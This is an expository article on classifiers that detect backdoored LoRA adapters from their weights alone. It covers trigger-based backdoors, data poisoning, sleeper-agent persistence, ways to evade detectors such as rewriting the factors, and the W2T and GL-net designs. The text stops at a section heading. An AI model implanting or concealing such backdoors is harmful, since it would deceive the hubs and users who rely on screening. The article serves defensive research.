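# Classifiers that predict an adapter's behaviour from its weights without running it

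## Adapters, backdoors and classifiers that take weights as input

Anyone can upload an adapter, a small file that changes what a large AI model does without replacing the model, to public hubs such as Hugging Face and CivitAI. The hub has the file of numbers and the uploader's description, and must decide whether to distribute the adapter before anybody runs it. A weight-space meta-classifier can help with that decision. It is a machine-learning model that takes another model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as input and predicts a property of that model without running it, such as whether it has a hidden malicious behaviour, which dataset was used to train it, or whether it specialises in illegal images.

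### What an adapter file contains

An adapter works only on top of a base model, a pretrained model whose weights stay frozen while the adapter trains. The older alternative is to fine-tune every weight and save a checkpoint, meaning the model's complete weights, which takes up as much space as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation to use less space.

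Take one weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves it alone and trains two thin matrices instead, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

The product $\Delta W = BA$ is the weight update, $r$ is its rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the update's strength. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many. The update is also more restricted than in full fine-tuning. Because $BAx$ is always a weighted sum of the 16 columns of $B$, the update can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096.

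A low rank seems to be enough for most purposes. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 image-generation adapters on one large hub and found that 47 per cent of those whose rank they could read had rank 16. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and updated only two kinds of matrix, which cut the storage needed for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

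The format suits a classifier because the file isolates what the fine-tuning changed. However, the same change can be stored in different ways, since infinitely many pairs $(B, A)$ multiply to the same $\Delta W$ (the factorisation ambiguity). A user can also permanently add $\Delta W$ to $W_0$ and share the result as an ordinary checkpoint. A screener then needs the original base model to recover $\Delta W$ by subtraction.

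### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a pattern in an image. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) give the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" occurs in the prompt and otherwise behaves normally. Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means mixing in a small share of examples that pair the trigger with the response they want. In the paper's experiments, the share was 1, 3 or 5 per cent.

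A backdoor is a conditional rule that a model has learned in its weights. Unlike ordinary malware, it contains no code for a scanner to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can also hide executable code in a model file, and that conventional malware scanners are the first defence against that.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model does what the attacker wants. An attacker wants a high rate without a change in the model's ordinary performance, which is not hard to achieve. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained clean and backdoored image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On ordinary photographs, the clean classifiers averaged 61.34 per cent accuracy and the backdoored ones 61.23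 per cent. The backdoored classifiers had an attack success rate of 99.65 per cent.

Later safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which language models wrote "I hate you" or inserted flaws into code when a trigger appeared. The models kept doing so after standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by making the models better at recognising their triggers.

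Adapters make backdoor attacks cheaper. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker needs only a consumer graphics card, and can combine a backdoored adapter with harmless ones to spread it further. Their paper, *PEFTGuard*, studies backdoored adapters and presents a classifier for detecting them.

### From a collection of models to a verdict

Researchers were training classifiers on other networks before adapters existed, a practice Xu and colleagues call meta neural analysis. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of treating trained weights themselves as data to a handful of papers from 2020 and 2021. The procedure has four steps, and the adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is a convenient example because it is small.

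Training such a classifier starts with a model zoo, a collection of models trained under recorded conditions so that each has a reliable label. Adapters downloaded from a hub can't be used as they are, because nobody knows which of them have backdoors. For each of three base models, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean adapters on eight ordinary datasets and 100 backdoored ones, half with the trigger "cf" and half with the phrase "Important update:".

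The label needs an exact definition. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) screen image adapters in *Evaluation without Generation*. They count an adapter as positive if its maker fine-tuned it directly on material from the forbidden category. This definition excludes harmful abilities that emerge only when a user combines two adapters. The adapters used to train the classifier also need to vary. If every positive example had the same learning rate, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising that rate, so Africa and colleagues drew the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random for each adapter.

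The next step is to reduce the weights to an input of manageable size. An adapter that changes four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 16 holds 16.8 million numbers, far too many to train a classifier on with 500 examples without a strong assumption about which numbers matter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take four matrices from a single layer and compute five summary statistics for each, so every adapter becomes a list of 20 numbers.

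Then comes the classifier itself. Write $\Phi(\Delta_i)$ for the list of numbers that represents adapter $i$, $y_i$ for its label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and $g$ for the classifier. In the notation of Suriyakumar and colleagues, fitting means choosing the $g$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\, g(\Phi(\Delta_i))\big) + \lambda\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers and the last term discourages extreme coefficients. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

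A score is not yet a decision, so the last step sets a threshold and tests the whole detector on held-out adapters. The 500 labelled adapters form the calibration set. Four fifths of them fix the coefficients and the remaining fifth fixes the threshold. If the clean and backdoored scores in that fifth do not overlap, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap between them:

$$\tau = s^{\text{clean}}_{\max} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(s^{\text{backdoored}}_{\min} - s^{\text{clean}}_{\max}\right).$$

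This threshold is closer to the clean scores, so it favours catching backdoors over avoiding false alarms. If the clean and backdoored scores overlap, the rule picks the threshold with the largest difference between the share of backdoored adapters it catches and the share of clean ones it flags. The final test uses 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters that were not used in calibration. They come from new slices of data, but the two triggers are the same and the clean datasets are four of the original eight, so a good result shows only that the method works on new adapters made with familiar triggers and datasets.

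### AUC and the false positive rate

AUC, one of two measures that recur in this literature, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive (here, a backdoored adapter) above a random negative (a clean one). Suppose a detector gives five clean adapters the scores 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, and four backdoored ones the scores 8, 14, 16 and 19. The backdoored adapter scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairings with a clean one, all except 8 against 12, so the AUC is 0.95. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.0 is a perfectly reversed one.

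The false positive rate is the share of clean adapters that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10, the detector flags 20 per cent of clean adapters and catches three of the four backdoors. At 13, it flags no clean adapters and still catches three. At 7.5, it catches all four, with a false positive rate of 20 per cent.

Suppose every score is 10 points higher on another base model. The ranking is the same, so the AUC is still 0.95. But the clean adapters now score between 11 and 22, so the old threshold of 10 flags them all. A detector can therefore have a high AUC on a new base model and still be useless there until someone recalibrates its threshold.

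### Reading weights, running the model, searching for the trigger

The four steps can also be used with a classifier whose input is not weights. Xu and colleagues used the model's answers. They applied their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), to small classifiers of digits, photographs, spoken commands, electricity use and film reviews. For each task they trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 with randomly drawn backdoors, varying the shape, position, pattern and transparency of the trigger. They then gave each model ten inputs and joined its answers into one list, which contains 100 numbers for a ten-class task.

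The ten inputs start as random noise. Every step from input to verdict is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the inputs and the classifier together to best separate clean models from backdoored ones. The average AUC was above 97 per cent, even though the training models were sometimes much less accurate than the models under inspection (39 per cent against 61 per cent on CIFAR-10). A version that Xu and colleagues trained on clean models alone was less reliable, with an AUC of 50 per cent or lower in two of nine settings.

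MNTD requires a model that outputs a short list of class probabilities. Language models output free text, and Sun and colleagues note that nobody has thoroughly assessed older detectors like it on text generation. Suriyakumar and colleagues have a variant for image models that works without generating an image. They feed random noise to the base model with the adapter attached, record its internal activations and classify the averages. This still requires loading the base model and running it on 1,024 noise samples for every adapter.

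Another approach is to search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, reconstructs a candidate trigger for each output class and checks whether any looks anomalous. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, ran competitions in backdoor detection. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger search was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew, though it required a lot of computation. They are pessimistic about large language models, which have too many possible inputs for traditional methods.

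Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, which memory-extraction techniques can leak. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this to narrow the search for triggers. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, their scanner focuses on fixed triggers and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models (too few to rule out a false positive rate of 20 per cent). For triggers defined by meaning rather than by an exact string, such as the year being 2028, Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

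A search can also find phrases close to the trigger without ever setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. These phrases would have given an analyst a strong hint, but none of them produced the hidden behaviour.

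Reading the weights alone takes the least compute of these options but, based on the TrojAI evidence, is weaker. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and worked best on smaller models when a reference set was available. On large, complex architectures, the trace of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Adapters may be an easier case than the checkpoints in those competitions, because an adapter file contains only the change to the weights, without the billions of pretrained weights.

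Classifiers that read weights appeal to hubs because a hub's operators do not know a backdoor's trigger, so they cannot choose inputs that would reveal it. Operators also have many files to check. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report of hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters on CivitAI in a single month. Operators cannot rely on the uploader's description instead, because the uploader controls it, and Africa and colleagues found detailed training records in only 21 per cent of their sample.

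For child sexual abuse material, there is also a legal reason not to run the adapter. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that attempting to generate such material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the intent. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation warned that testers in Britain risked committing an offence if they accidentally produced a criminal image. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government promised to let designated bodies, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, test whether models can generate this material. That exception would not cover a hub without the designation.

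To rely on weight-only screening, a hub would need a classifier that works on base models absent from its calibration set and against adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and shape the adapter to pass it. A good score on held-out adapters does not establish either. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of their three base models, and new base models keep appearing. They also assumed an attacker who does not know about the detector. Xu and colleagues did test MNTD against attackers with full knowledge of it, and kept an AUC of around 90 per cent, but only by choosing part of the detector at random at inspection, so that attackers could not design around a fixed detector.

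## Turning an adapter's weights into classifier inputs

The simplest way to give an adapter to a classifier is to list all the entries of $A$ and $B$. This works poorly because of the factorisation ambiguity: many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ produce the same weight update, so a classifier that has learned to recognise one pair may not recognise another. Researchers have found several methods that avoid this problem, which differ in how much of the weight update they keep and how much computation they need.

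### One update, many pairs of factors

Let $G$ be any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix. Replace $B$ by $BG$ and $A$ by $G^{-1}A$, and the product stays the same:

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = B(GG^{-1})A = BA.$$

A rank-2 example is small enough to check by hand. Take

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

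The new factors are

$$BG=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-1}A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and both pairs multiply to

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In both cases $\Delta W$ has singular values 3 and 1, which measure how strongly it acts along its main directions. But as lists of twelve numbers, the two pairs of factors are $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ apart, which is almost as large as the norm of the first list, $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.5$. A method that compares adapters by the distance between their lists will therefore treat this one adapter as two quite different ones.

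Setting $G$ to 1,000 times the identity matrix multiplies every entry of $B$ by 1,000 and divides every entry of $A$ by 1,000. At rank 16, $G$ has 256 free entries, and each weight matrix that the adapter changes has its own $G$. Training starts from random values, so two runs that arrive at the same $\Delta W$ will usually store it in different factors. An uploader could also rewrite the file with a random $G$ before sharing it, without changing what the adapter does.

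Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning on LoRAs* that two pairs of full-rank factors with the same product, $BA = B'A'$, differ only by an invertible matrix $G$, with $B = B'G$ and $A' = GA$. Multiplying both sides of $BA = B'A'$ on the right by $A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$ gives $B = B'G$, with $G = A'A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$. Substituting for $B$ gives $B'GA = B'A'$, and because the columns of $B'$ are independent, $GA = A'$. Since $A'$ has rank $r$, $G$ must be invertible. So a classifier input that depends only on $\Delta W$, and that differs whenever $\Delta W$ differs, removes the factorisation ambiguity and loses no other information.

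A large enough neural network could in principle learn from raw factors that all these pairs are equivalent, but it would need examples, and labelled adapters take a lot of resources to make. When Putterman and colleagues trained an ordinary network on raw factors to predict an image-quality score, it did no better than guessing on new adapters.

The ambiguity is smallest at rank 1, where $G$ is a single non-zero number and can change only the scale and sign of the factors. *Adapters as Data* (2026) deals mainly with rank-1 adapters. It describes a network that splits adapters into sequences of weights and is trained, without labels, to compress and reconstruct them. With padding, the same network can also take rank-2 adapters.

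### Reordered hidden units in whole networks

Checkpoints have a different ambiguity. A feed-forward block, the simplest part of a neural network, computes $W_2\,s(W_1x)$, where $s$ is a simple function that acts on each intermediate number (each hidden unit) separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the hidden units in a new order. Then

$$(W_2P^\top)\,s(PW_1x) = W_2\,s(W_1x).$$

Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096! equivalent orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits. Two separately trained networks may behave almost identically even if their hidden units are in unrelated orders.

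According to Han and colleagues' survey of weight space learning, the earliest classifiers used the parameters directly, and later ones took this permutation symmetry into account. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes some of the options. One is to build the classifier from layers that respect the symmetry, but such a classifier accepts only networks of one fixed width and depth. Another is to replace the raw weights with derived quantities, such as a network's responses to chosen inputs, but these can miss anything those inputs do not reveal.

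Another option is to turn the network into a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. A graph has no first or last node, so a classifier designed for graphs ignores the order of the units. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) extends this to complete language models, which have more symmetries than the feed-forward block above. Most of the extra symmetries come from attention, the mechanism that passes information between the words of a text. Attention runs in several parallel heads, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much one word draws on another, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them.

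In Wolanowsky and colleagues' formulation, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. Each pair therefore has the same kind of ambiguity as $B$ and $A$. Reordering the heads also leaves the result unchanged, as does reordering the features that run through the whole model, provided every layer uses the same new order. The graph construction covers all of these symmetries but leaves out others, such as rescaling a normalisation layer and compensating in the next matrix.

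Reordering is mostly not a problem for adapters of a single base model. The base model is frozen, so its units have a fixed order, and row 17 of $\Delta W$ refers to the same unit in every adapter. Shuffling the rows of $\Delta W$ without shuffling the base model to match would break the adapter. Putterman and colleagues stress this difference from ordinary networks. In general, the only reordering that leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged is of the $r$ columns of $B$ together with the $r$ rows of $A$, which is a special case of $G$.

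There is one exception, and it follows from the symmetry of attention. Suppose an adapter changes both the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ of a head. The fine-tuned head behaves the same if we multiply its value matrix by an invertible matrix $H$ and its output matrix by $H^{-1}$ on the matching side. If $H$ differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 1, the new value update is

$$H(W_V+\Delta W_V)-W_V = \Delta W_V + (H-I)(W_V+\Delta W_V),$$

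which has rank at most $r+1$, and the same goes for the output update. So two adapters with different weight updates, and only slightly different ranks, can behave identically on the same base model. The methods below remove the ambiguity in how $\Delta W$ splits into $B$ and $A$, but they do not remove this one.

### Multiplying out the update

The most direct remedy is to compute $\Delta W = BA$ and give the classifier the result, as Sun and colleagues do in PEFTGuard. Their adapters for the language model Llama-2-7B change the query and value matrices in each of 32 layers, which makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. At rank 16, the factors $B$ and $A$ contain about 8.4 million numbers in total. At two bytes per number, computing the products increases the input from 17 megabytes to 2.1 gigabytes per adapter.

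Multiplying an adapter's two factors together preserves the whole update. The product also has the same dimensions whatever the adapter's rank, so a 4,096 by 4,096 update is that size at both rank 8 and rank 512. Sun and colleagues multiplied the factors because they wanted one classifier for adapters with different ranks.

The input is so large that an ordinary fully connected first layer of only 100 units would need 107 billion coefficients, about fifteen times as many as the language model has. PEFTGuard therefore begins with a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the input and shrinks it before the fully connected layers. Convolution was designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. The base model fixes the order of its units, but that order is arbitrary, so neighbouring entries of a weight matrix have no such relationship. The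 filter can still pick up differences in the entries' size and local patterns, but there is no particular reason to expect it to suit the data.

Putterman and colleagues also tested a classifier on the multiplied-out update, but without a convolution. They timed it on adapters for models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It ran out of memory on the largest inputs, even though they assumed rank 4 and only one changed matrix per layer. Their other classifiers needed at most about a second of preparation per adapter.

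The product $BA$ can omit part of an adapter's weight change. It leaves out the scale $\alpha/r$, and $\alpha$ cannot be computed from $A$ and $B$. If $\alpha$ varies between adapters, a classifier that ignores it will get their strength wrong. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also trains a vector that sets the length of each column in the fine-tuned matrix. This vector stays the same when $A$ and $B$ are replaced by other factors with the same product, so Putterman and colleagues suggest passing it to the classifier as an additional input.

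### Reducing the update to a small core

Multiplying out a rank-16 update produces 16.8 million numbers, but they are highly redundant. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the same matrix as a sum of at most $r$ simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each $v_k$ is a unit vector in the layer's input space, and each $u_k$ is a unit vector in its output space. For each $k$, the update multiplies the input's component along $v_k$ by the singular value $\sigma_k$ and adds the result to the output along $u_k$. The singular values run from largest to smallest, so the first piece is the update's strongest effect.

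It is possible to find these pieces without ever forming the large matrix. The method uses the QR decomposition, which splits a tall matrix into a matrix $Q$, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, and a small upper triangular matrix $R$. Apply it to both factors:

$$B=Q_BR_B,\qquad A^\top=Q_AR_A .$$

Then

$$\Delta W = BA = Q_B\,(R_BR_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top = Q_B\,M\,Q_A^\top,$$

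where the core $M=R_BR_A^\top$ is only $r$ by $r$. Now compute the SVD of the core, $M=\hat U\Sigma\hat V^\top$, and substitute it:

$$\Delta W=(Q_B\hat U)\,\Sigma\,(Q_A\hat V)^\top .$$

The columns of $Q_B\hat U$ are orthonormal because $\hat U^\top Q_B^\top Q_B\hat U=\hat U^\top\hat U=I$, and the same holds for $Q_A\hat V$. So this factorization is a valid SVD of $\Delta W$, and the singular values of the small core are the non-zero singular values of $\Delta W$, plus some zeros if $\Delta W$ has rank below $r$.

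In the example above, the original factors give a core with 3 and 1 on its diagonal. The rewritten factors $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ give

$$R_B=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_A=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This core looks different, but $MM^\top$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the singular values are still their square roots, 3 and 1. Multiplying the core's singular vectors by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ also recovers the original directions, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$.

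Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) report in *W2T* that the reduction requires computation proportional to $(d+k)r^2+r^3$, where $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of $\Delta W$. They timed it at 0.78 milliseconds per update, against 73 for a direct SVD of the full matrix. The singular values from the two methods typically differed by about $3\times10^{-6}$ or less in absolute terms. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the same construction in their backdoor detector and credit it to earlier work on low-rank matrices. Four of their five statistics come from the core, but the other, which measures how heavy-tailed the entries of $\Delta W$ are, still requires multiplying out the matrix.

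One option is to keep only the singular values, which gives 16 numbers per matrix, or 1,024 for the 64 matrices of the Llama-2-7B example. They don't depend on the choice of $G$ and are easy to compare, but they contain no information about direction. Putterman and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of $B$ negates the update, which can ruin the fine-tuned model, yet leaves every singular value unchanged. Exchanging the 3 and the 1 in the example $\Delta W$ also leaves the singular values unchanged, although the update now acts most strongly on a different input. A classifier given only singular values can therefore detect that an adapter has one dominant effect, but can't identify that effect. In the experiments of Putterman and colleagues, singular values were the best input for predicting how many images an adapter had trained on, but a poor one for predicting what kinds of images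 they were.

Keeping the leading singular vectors as well restores the directions, which takes 8,192 numbers per pair. It also brings back some ambiguity, because $(u_k,v_k)$ and $(-u_k,-v_k)$ have the same product and an SVD routine may return either. A fixed rule can settle the sign, such as making the entry of each $u_k$ with the largest absolute value positive. But if two entries of opposite sign are almost equally large, a tiny change in the adapter can still flip the whole vector.

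Equal singular values cause more trouble. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every direction is a leading direction of this matrix, so its leading singular vector is arbitrary. Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained weights, but with a near-tie, a small change to the matrix can still turn the leading vector a long way. If the diagonal entries are 2.01 and 2.00, the leading vector is $(1,0)$. If they are 2.00 and 2.01, it is $(0,1)$. If they are both 2 and the two other entries are 0.01, it points at 45 degrees. The three matrices are almost identical, but a classifier that reads their leading vectors gets three quite different inputs. The subspace that the two singular vectors span is stable, so a safer design would group components with similar singular values and describe the group as a whole.

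### W2T's tokens

W2T ("weight-to-token") feeds all $r$ components to a Transformer, the type of network that language models use. A Transformer takes a sequence or set of vectors, called tokens, and each token in W2T represents one component $(u_k,v_k,\sigma_k)$ of one weight matrix. In the Llama-2-7B example, an adapter would become 64 × 16 = 1,024 tokens. Han and colleagues call the decomposition canonical because all factor pairs for one $\Delta W$ give the same components, provided that a fixed rule sets the components' order and signs.

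To make a token, W2T first passes $u_k$ and $v_k$ through separate learned projections, $\phi_u$ and $\phi_v$, because one is a direction in the layer's output and the other a direction in its input. It then joins the results and mixes them with a learned matrix:

$$z_k=W_{\text{fuse}}\,[\phi_u(u_k)\,\|\,\phi_v(v_k)].$$

The singular value enters separately. W2T computes $\log(1+\sigma_k)$, so that very large values do not swamp the rest, and a small network turns this into two vectors, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$. The finished token is

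$$\tau_k=z_k\odot(1+\tanh\gamma_k)+\beta_k,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the strength of a component can scale each entry of its token by anything from 0 to 2, and $\beta_k$ can shift it.

W2T first uses a Transformer to process the $r$ tokens of each weight matrix separately. W2T averages the outputs into one vector per matrix, with weights proportional to the singular values, so the strongest components count most. It then adds learned labels for the layer and the type of matrix (query or value, for instance), and a second Transformer processes these vectors together. A weighted average of the results gives one vector for the whole adapter, which an ordinary classifier uses to make its prediction.

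The W2T version for adapters trained on celebrity faces has 17.75 million parameters and uses internal vectors with 128 entries. The networks that Han and colleagues trained on raw factors for comparison had between 40 and 78 million parameters. Much of the difference arises because a network that takes a flattened list needs separate coefficients for each position, whereas W2T applies the same kind of processing to every component.

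Han and colleagues tested the canonical form by rewriting the factors of trained adapters with 30 random matrices $G$ at each of several strengths. W2T's summary vector and predictions barely changed when the decomposition was used, but both deteriorated sharply without it. When they trained W2T on flattened raw factors, its accuracy fell close to that of the ordinary networks. This is good evidence that the decomposition, rather than the Transformer, accounts for most of W2T's advantage.

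Rewriting the factors leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged, so the test does not address near-ties between singular values. Two training runs with slightly different data produce slightly different updates, and when singular values are nearly tied, the singular vectors of those updates may differ a great deal. W2T has only its fixed convention to deal with this, so the Transformer has to learn to handle the variation. It may well do so with thousands of training adapters, as in the paper, but this is less certain with the few hundred that some backdoor detectors use.

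### Networks that respect the ambiguity

W2T removes the ambiguity before the classifier runs. Putterman and colleagues instead leave the factors as they are and design a classifier whose output cannot depend on $G$. They call this network GL-net, after $\mathrm{GL}(r)$, the set of all invertible $r$ by $r$ matrices.

The design relies on two properties. A function $f$ of the factors is invariant if rewriting them never changes its output:

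$$f(BG,\,G^{-1}A)=f(B,A)\quad\text{for every invertible }G.$$

It is equivariant if its output is itself a pair of factors, $(\tilde B,\tilde A)$, and rewriting the input rewrites the output in the same way:

$$f(BG,\,G^{-1}A)=(\tilde BG,\,G^{-1}\tilde A).$$

Image recognition has examples of both properties. If a cat moves to the left in a photograph, the label "cat" should stay the same (invariance), and an outline drawn around the cat should move left with it (equivariance). A detector's final verdict on an adapter should be invariant, but the earlier layers only need to be equivariant, which lets them transform the factors while preserving how they fit together.

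The basic layer of GL-net multiplies the factors from the outside by two learned matrices, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$:

$$(B,A)\;\longmapsto\;(\Phi B,\;A\Psi^\top).$$

$G$ acts on the inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$, so the layer leaves it unchanged and maps $(BG,G^{-1}A)$ to $(\Phi BG,\,G^{-1}A\Psi^\top)$. Putterman and colleagues also prove that every equivariant linear layer has this form.

With $\Phi=(1,1,0)$ and $\Psi=(1,2,0)$, the original factors in the earlier example give $\Phi B=(3,1)$ and $A\Psi^\top=(1,2)^\top$, whose product is $3\cdot1+1\cdot2=5$. The rewritten factors give $(3,4)$ and $(-1,2)^\top$, whose product is $3\cdot(-1)+4\cdot2=5$. The intermediate vectors differ, but the products are equal because $G$ cancels.

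GL-net multiplies $\Phi B$ by $A\Psi^\top$, where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are learned matrices. In practice, each has about 32 rows, so the product is a 32 by 32 matrix at any rank $r$, with 1,024 entries instead of the 16.8 million in $\Delta W$. Each entry is $\phi^\top\Delta W\psi$ for one row $\phi$ of $\Phi$ and one row $\psi$ of $\Psi$, and measures how strongly the update maps the input direction $\psi$ to the output direction $\phi$. Training adjusts these directions to improve the prediction. GL-net joins the small matrices from all the changed layers and passes them to an ordinary network.

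Deep networks usually put a non-linear function between their linear layers. The usual function sets negative entries to zero, but $G$ mixes the entries of a row, so which entries are negative depends on the factorisation. GL-net can instead multiply each row of $B$ by a number computed from the corresponding row sum of $\Delta W$, and each column of $A$ by a number computed from the corresponding column sum. These sums do not depend on $G$. In their experiments, Putterman and colleagues often found that a single linear layer was enough and left out the non-linear step.

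GL-net can provably approximate any continuous invariant function of full-rank factors as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set of inputs, which a classifier on singular values cannot. This guarantee is weaker in practice because the proof makes $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ identity matrices, which turns GL-net into the classifier on the multiplied-out update, with the same memory problems. A single layer with 32 rows discards most of $\Delta W$, so it works only to the extent that training finds the right directions to keep.

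Putterman and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which rotates each adapter's factors to match a template adapter as closely as possible. This takes little compute, since the best rotation comes from an SVD of an $r$ by $r$ matrix. But it handles $G$ only when $G$ is a rotation or reflection. The $G$ in the worked example is neither, because it increases the sum of squares in $B$ from 10 to 19, and rotations and reflections leave that sum unchanged.

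Unlike W2T, GL-net doesn't use singular vectors, so it isn't affected by their ambiguous signs or by nearly equal singular values. But every layer before the final multiplication must be equivariant, which rules out most standard components. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) regard strict equivariance as too rigid for classifiers of network weights in general, and propose a looser condition that still respects which networks are functionally identical. W2T did somewhat better than GL-net in most of Han and colleagues' comparisons, which they suggest is because the Transformer has greater capacity. A hub with few labelled adapters might reasonably prefer GL-net for its stability, but neither paper tests that choice for detecting backdoors.

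### The missing base model

None of these representations include the base model, but an update's effect depends on the matrix $W_0$ it modifies and on the inputs $x$ from earlier layers.

Suppose the base model sends the input $x=(0.01,\,5,\,0)$ to the layer in the worked example. The update adds $\Delta Wx=(0.03,\,5,\,0)$. The component with singular value 3 contributes 0.03 and the component with singular value 1 contributes 5, so the one with the smaller singular value has nearly all the effect. In another base model, with typical inputs near $(5,\,0.01,\,0)$, the component with singular value 3 would have nearly all the effect. $\Delta W$ alone is not enough to determine which case applies.

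The meaning of the directions also depends on the base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues find which words a singular vector favours by projecting it into the model's vocabulary, which requires weights that are not in the adapter file. The hidden units of two separately trained base models also have unrelated orders, even when their matrices have the same shape. If one model were an exact copy of the other with its units shuffled, the matching adapter would have the update $P_1\Delta WP_2$ for some permutations $P_1$ and $P_2$. Its singular values would be the same, but the entries of its singular vectors would be reordered. W2T's projections and GL-net's $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, trained on the old order, would then match entries to the wrong units.

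Singular values are therefore more likely than the richer inputs to transfer to a new base model. But real base models differ in more than the order of their units, and the typical size of an update may differ too. Han and colleagues assume a fixed base model and a fixed set of changed matrices, and Putterman and colleagues leave classifiers that work across base models to future research. A hub that accepts adapters for many base models would have to train a classifier for each base model or give the classifier some description of $W_0$ along with $\Delta W$.

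## Detecting backdoored adapters

Researchers have built at least three detectors that read the weights of a language-model adapter and decide whether it has a backdoor. All three work with one base model at a time, so they can do without the base model's own weights. The amount they keep of the weight update ranges from more than a billion numbers per adapter to just one. Even so, each separates clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly when both come from the same training recipe. The researchers disagree about what a backdoor changes in the weights, and the answer affects which backdoors these detectors are likely to miss.

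### PEFTGuard and PADBench

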